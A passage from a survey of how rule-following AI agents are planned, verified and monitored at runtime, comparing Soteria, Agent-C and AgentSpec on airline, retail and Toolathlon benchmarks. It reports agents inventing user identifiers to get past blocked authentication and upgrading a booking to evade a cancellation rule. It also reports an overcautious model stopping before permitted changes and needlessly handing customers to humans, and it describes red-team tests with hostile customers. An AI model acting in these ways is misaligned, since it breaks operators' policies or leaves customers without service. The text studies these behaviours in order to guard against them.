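They tested the method on four families of problems in which the agent performed one action and received one new goal at each step. Each series had a time limit of one hour. With stored automata, the program added 892 of 1,230 goals, while a version that rebuilt the automata from rewritten formulas added 692. In a series about watering one plant for longer and longer periods, the program averaged 9 seconds per goal with stored automata and 155 seconds when it rebuilt them. Neither version added any goals in the series with a nine-bit or ten-bit counter, because the first automaton was too large to build in time.

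The goals in these tests were all compatible, so the tests show how fast the program adds goals but not how an agent copes with conflicts. The method detects a conflict but doesn't choose which goals to drop. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest ranking the goals and keeping the highest-ranked ones that the agent can achieve together. For the administrator, this would mean ranking the backup rule above any later request.

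### The approaches compared

| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Main cost | What happens on failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan with compiled rules | goal and rules hold on the predicted trace | each action has its one modelled outcome, and the agent follows the plan | search before execution | no plan, or an unnoticed violation if the model is wrong |
| Strong strategy | goal and rules hold for every modelled outcome | the model lists every outcome, and the agent follows the strategy | up to doubly exponential time in the length of the rules | no strategy, or an unnoticed violation if the model is wrong |
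| Halting monitor | "nothing bad happens" rules hold on the observed steps | the monitor receives every relevant step and can stop it | automaton or progression | the agent stops with the task unfinished |
| Edit automaton | some obligations hold as well | the monitor can safely delay actions or perform them itself | as for a halting monitor, plus the inserted actions | the monitor withholds or adds actions |
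| Four-verdict monitor | reports a violation as soon as no continuation could repair it | the monitor receives every relevant state or action | automaton or progression | a report, with no intervention |
| Shield | the objective remains achievable | the model lists every outcome, and the shield reads the current state correctly | winning region computed beforehand | the shield blocks the action, but can't undo an unmodelled event |
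| Regression check | the rest of the plan still works from the actual state | the model has the right effects for the remaining actions | one formula per step | the plan stops and the agent needs a new one |
| Replanning | the past steps and the new plan together satisfy the rules | the model is right, and the planner keeps the rules' saved state | a new search each time | no plan if a dead end or a permanent violation has already occurred |
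| Incremental synthesis | old and new goals hold for every modelled outcome | the model lists every outcome, and the program keeps the automata | up to doubly exponential time in the length of the goals | a report of the conflict, without a decision on which goal to drop |

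## Planning ahead and runtime checks tested on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model with a list of tools, such as functions that look up a booking or delete a file. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, a program runs the tool, and the model reads the result before it writes the next call. The agent may depart from a plan at any step, even a plan it wrote itself. It also gets much of the information it needs only from tool results. For instance, an airline agent may have to look up how old a booking is before it can determine whether cancellation is allowed. And because the model writes the arguments, it can make them up.

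Blocking unsafe tool calls doesn't ensure that agents complete their tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a runtime checker stopped up to 94 per cent of the tool calls that broke the rules. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. The study's term for this gap is the "verifier tax". Once blocked, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past authentication.

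### Planners, model checkers and runtime rules

In LLM+P (Liu and colleagues, 2023), the language model only translates the task into PDDL, and a classical planner finds the plan. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) notes that these plans are sound, but that the method lacks rich data types and doesn't enforce anything during execution.

VeriPlan (2025) has a language model generate a plan, then checks the plan against rules in LTL using a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible runs for violations of a formula. According to Dantas and colleagues, a study with 12 people found that this improved the quality of their plans and their satisfaction. VeriPlan's plans are fixed lists of steps, so they can't branch on a result that arrives later, and VeriPlan doesn't monitor execution.

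AgentSpec (2025) does not need a plan. Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the call. Checking a rule takes milliseconds.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which also works without a plan, but whose rules can describe the order of calls and compare their data. One rule for a shop lets the agent open an order only if it has already successfully looked up a user by email and the order belongs to that user. Agent-C reads the order's owner directly from the shop's database, so a false claim by the agent can't satisfy the rule. Whenever the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses an automated solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C blocks the call and the model has to produce another.

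With open-weight models, Agent-C can rewind the output to the start of the faulty call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities that this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again for a whole new call. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded on 42 per cent of the shop tasks with rewinding and 37 per cent with prompting again.

Like other runtime supervisors, Agent-C can't add a required action that the agent has left out. If the agent migrates and then tries to finish without giving the required notice, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. The proof that complete runs obey the rules covers only runs that end without this error.

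### How Soteria checks a plan

Soteria combines a plan checked in advance with a runtime monitor. Its rules are first-order formulas about tool calls, not PDDL3 constraints or LTLf formulas. The administrator's backup rule would be

∀m: migrate. ∃b: backup. b ≺ m ∧ b.database = m.database ∧ b.result = true,

where b ≺ m means that call b came before call m. Every migration needs an earlier backup of the same database, and the backup tool must have reported success. The fresh check is also possible: for every deletion and every migration before it, some verification must lie between them. Another kind of condition concerns where a value came from. For example, a refund amount must derive from the result of an earlier booking lookup, so the agent can't simply invent one.

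A language model drafts these rules from the organisation's policy documents. People then correct the drafts and compare them with the policy clause by clause. Each tool also gets a contract that states what must be true of its inputs and what the tool guarantees about its result.

For each request, a language model writes a plan as a guarded transition system, which is a graph whose edges are tool calls. The agent may take an edge only if its condition, called a guard, is true. Here is a plan for a database called payroll.

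| Plan state | Guard | Tool call | Next plan state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | – | b := backup(payroll) | saved |
| saved | b is true | migrate(payroll) | moved |
| saved | b is false | – | stopped |
| moved | – | v := verify(payroll) | checked |
| checked | v is true | delete-old(payroll) | done |
| checked | v is false | – | stopped |

Nobody knows b or v when the model writes this plan, so the verification has to cover every value they might take. For each plan state s, Soteria computes a formula Σ(s) that describes all the values the variables can have on arrival. An edge with guard g contributes Σ(s) ∧ g to the next state, plus whatever the tool's contract guarantees about the result. If several edges lead to the same state, Soteria joins their contributions with "or". It then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check three things:

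- Contracts: whenever the plan calls a tool, Σ(s) ∧ g implies the tool's precondition.
- Progress: Σ(s) is satisfiable for every state before the end, and it implies that at least one guard is true. If the model had left out the row for a failed backup, the plan could get stuck in the state "saved", and this check would fail.
- Rules: the verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path, with their order, arguments and results. At every final state, each rule must be true of the log.

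In the payroll plan, every path with a migration has an earlier payroll backup with the result "true". The path that stops after a failed backup contains no migration, so it satisfies the rule too. If the plan included the migration regardless of b, Dafny would reject it, because b might be false.

The progress check doesn't guarantee that the task gets done, since stopping safely also counts as reaching an end. Soteria also rejects plans with loops, so "restore and try again until it works" has to be written as a fixed number of attempts.

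If a plan fails verification, the language model receives the error message and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. After that, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified plan. Soteria also keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancellations, to make success more likely. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's contract without examining its steps again.

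### What happens when the agent leaves the plan

During execution, the agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. Once the backup has succeeded, for example, the branch for a failed backup disappears. The agent can still call any tool.

If the agent tries to migrate first, the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace, finds no earlier backup and blocks the migration. The agent receives the reason, and the flowchart still shows the backup as its next step. Under AgentSpec, the agent would have to work out the next step itself, as would a Soteria agent whose flowchart has no suitable branch.

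The monitor checks the tool calls made so far against the written rules. Unlike a shield, it doesn't predict what the tools might do. It also compares each result with the tool's contract and aborts the run if the result doesn't match, though a false report of success can still satisfy the contract.

Soteria also has a strict mode, which permits only the calls that the plan allows at each point. If a customer who is cancelling one booking also asks about another, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup, while the normal mode allows it.

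### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They also used 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, which involve long sequences of work with files, documents and a terminal. They ran four language models at low reasoning effort, with one attempt per task. They compared Soteria with an agent given the policy only as text, AgentSpec, NeMo Guardrails (in which a language model judges each call), and Agent Behavioral Contracts (which checks contracts at runtime).

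A run succeeds if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule. The table compares Soteria with the best alternative for each model, and its cost with that of the unguarded agent.

| Benchmark | Model | Success, best alternative (%) | Success, Soteria (%) | Cost per task, unguarded ($) | Cost per task, Soteria ($) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
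| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 0.020 | 0.134 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 0.076 | 0.132 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 0.318 | 0.796 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 20.2 | 35.1 | 0.036 | 0.154 |
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 | 45.6 | 0.031 | 0.132 |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 0.074 | 0.195 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 0.370 | 0.640 |
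| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3 | 11.6 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3 | 16.3 | 0.212 | 0.037 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 0.341 | 0.083 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 0.972 | 0.431 |

Soteria broke no rules in these runs, while each alternative broke at least one rule in at least 7 per cent of its tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 was too cautious in the retail tasks without Soteria, and its retail result has little to do with preventing violations. Without Soteria, it made the expected change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one, and it passed the customer to a human in 23 tasks. In one exchange, it identified the customer, the order and the product in 11 calls, then stopped without making the change. With a plan that named the next step, it always made the change.

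All success rates on Toolathlon were low. Soteria's best was 18.6 per cent, or 8 of 43 tasks. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 tasks, but only 5 without a violation. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 4 tasks with Soteria and 7 without a guard. He and colleagues conclude that safety and utility need not be traded off. The airline and retail results are consistent with this, since Soteria completed at least as many tasks there as every alternative, even when violations are ignored. On Toolathlon, however, both Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a guard.

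Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent on the airline and retail tasks, because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, one plan was enough, and Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent. He et al. attribute the saving to fewer wasted steps.

### What each part contributes

He and colleagues also tested Soteria on the airline tasks, adding one part at a time. "Completed" includes tasks with violations, and "violation-free" is the percentage of tasks without violations, which He and colleagues call conformance.

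| Configuration | Model | Completed (%) | Success (%) | Violation-free (%) | Violations | Cost per task ($) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan without verification | GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 44 | 74 | 13 | 0.102 |
| + verification | GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 46 | 80 | 10 | 0.150 |
| + sub-plans | GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 50 | 80 | 12 | 0.149 |
| + monitor | GPT-5.4-mini | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0.125 |
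| Plan without verification | Gemini 3 Flash | 58 | 32 | 54 | 27 | 0.112 |
| + verification | Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 32 | 56 | 24 | 0.150 |
| + sub-plans | Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 38 | 58 | 22 | 0.120 |
| + monitor | Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 62 | 100 | 0 | 0.134 |

Verifying the plan had little effect on what the agents did. With GPT-5.4-mini, it removed 3 of 13 violations and raised success by one task out of 50. With Gemini 3 Flash, it removed 3 of 27 violations and left success unchanged. The remaining violations probably came mostly from agents departing from their plans, because few plans failed verification once sub-plans were available. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The monitor then eliminated the remaining violations for both models.

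The experiment doesn't test a monitor without a plan or with an unverified one, so it can't show how much verification helps once a monitor is in place. The closest substitute is AgentSpec. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing Soteria only three retries per plan to save money. Soteria succeeded on 50.8 per cent of the tasks on average and AgentSpec on 48.0 per cent, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so Soteria's advantage in task success is uncertain for this model. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

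Soteria's agents also had a library of already-checked procedures, which the other agents lacked. Giving an unguarded agent the same procedures as text would show how much of the improvement comes from the instructions alone.

### What 100 per cent conformance means

The violation score uses the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor almost guarantees a perfect score. He and colleagues also report that they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the final rules partly reflect these tasks. A better test would use new tasks and have other people judge the runs against the original policy.

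Such judges might find policy violations that the published formulas miss. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formulas require the flight to be cancelled or delayed and the amount to be $100 or $50 per passenger, but they don't tie the amount to the reason. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay without violating the formulas. The printed formulas are abbreviated, so the software may be stricter.

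Another gap appears in an example that He and colleagues use against the unguarded agent. A customer wanted to cancel a booking that wasn't eligible for cancellation, so the agent upgraded it to business class, which is eligible, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their monitor would have blocked that cancellation because the agent hadn't checked whether any flight had already taken place. But none of the 24 listed airline rules seems to forbid the workaround itself, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and made the missing check could still cancel.

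An agent can also avoid violations by doing less. On Toolathlon, AgentSpec with GPT-5.4-mini kept 93 per cent of the tasks free of violations but succeeded on none. Soteria with Gemini 3 Flash wrote 62 files, while the unguarded agent wrote 281. Soteria's plans added a step to read each file back, but writing fewer files also gave it fewer chances to break the rules about writing. Task completion is better evidence for Soteria than violation counts, because the benchmarks' evaluators measure it independently of the rules.

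### Zero violations without a plan

Agent-C had already achieved 100 per cent conformance without a plan, but He and colleagues didn't test it. Kamath and colleagues ran Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Here "success" again means completing the task without breaking a rule.

| Model | Tasks | Success, unguarded (%) | Success, Agent-C (%) | Violation-free, unguarded (%) | Violation-free, Agent-C (%) |
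| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 76.5 | 80.5 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 42.0 | 43.5 | 70.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 71.0 | 73.6 | 91.9 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 38.0 | 42.8 | 71.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 25.5 | 53.3 | 37.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 17.3 | 35.8 | 35.3 | 100 |

An agent therefore doesn't need a verified plan to avoid violations of this kind. It is unclear whether a plan would help it complete more tasks than Agent-C does, because the two experiments used different tasks, models and rules. With the stronger models, Agent-C improved success by only 1.5 to 5 points, while Soteria improved it by 32 points or more with Claude Opus 4.6 on airline and retail tasks. But the unguarded models in the Agent-C experiment already did much better on retail than in the Soteria experiment, which left less room for improvement.

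Kamath et al. also wrote 34 tasks in which a customer tries to get the agent to do something forbidden, such as refunding an order to the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail cases when unguarded, and in none with Agent-C. They count a run as harmful only if it also breaks a rule, so a system that never breaks a rule always scores zero. He et al. didn't report a test with hostile customers.

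AgentSpec performed worse in both papers than in its developers' own tests. Dantas and colleagues report that in those tests it prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by code-writing agents. Kamath and colleagues found that it kept 65 to 86 per cent of the ordinary τ-bench tasks free of violations, depending on the model and benchmark. Both teams had translated their own rules into AgentSpec's format, which may have caused some of the violations.

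### The evidence across the literature

Dantas and colleagues searched systematically for studies up to the end of May 2026 and don't cover Soteria. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty, which means further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. One of the seven is that runtime enforcement achieves 100 per cent conformance in closed domains, which is based on Agent-C and AgentSpec. Soteria's results also support this claim, but its developers again wrote the rules and ran the tests.

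The verifier tax also gets the lowest grade, since it comes from a single study with two open-weight models. The Soteria experiment shows a milder example of the tax on retail tasks, where each of the three runtime guardrails lowered Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 46.5 per cent to between 29.8 and 38.6 per cent. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec and NeMo Guardrails raised its success rate slightly. Agent-C improved success in every comparison with an unguarded agent. Blocking may therefore reduce success less when the agent also gets help finding a permitted call, as it does with Agent-C and Soteria.

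Dantas and colleagues recommend runtime monitoring for agents that plan as they go, because checks before execution need a complete plan. Soteria partly avoids this problem by replanning after each customer message and including branches for results that aren't available yet. Dantas and colleagues also list verified replanning as an open problem: when a system blocks an action, it should generate new steps that satisfy all the rules. Agent-C does this one call at a time. Soteria points the agent back to its existing plan, which helps only if the agent's earlier steps haven't made that plan unusable.
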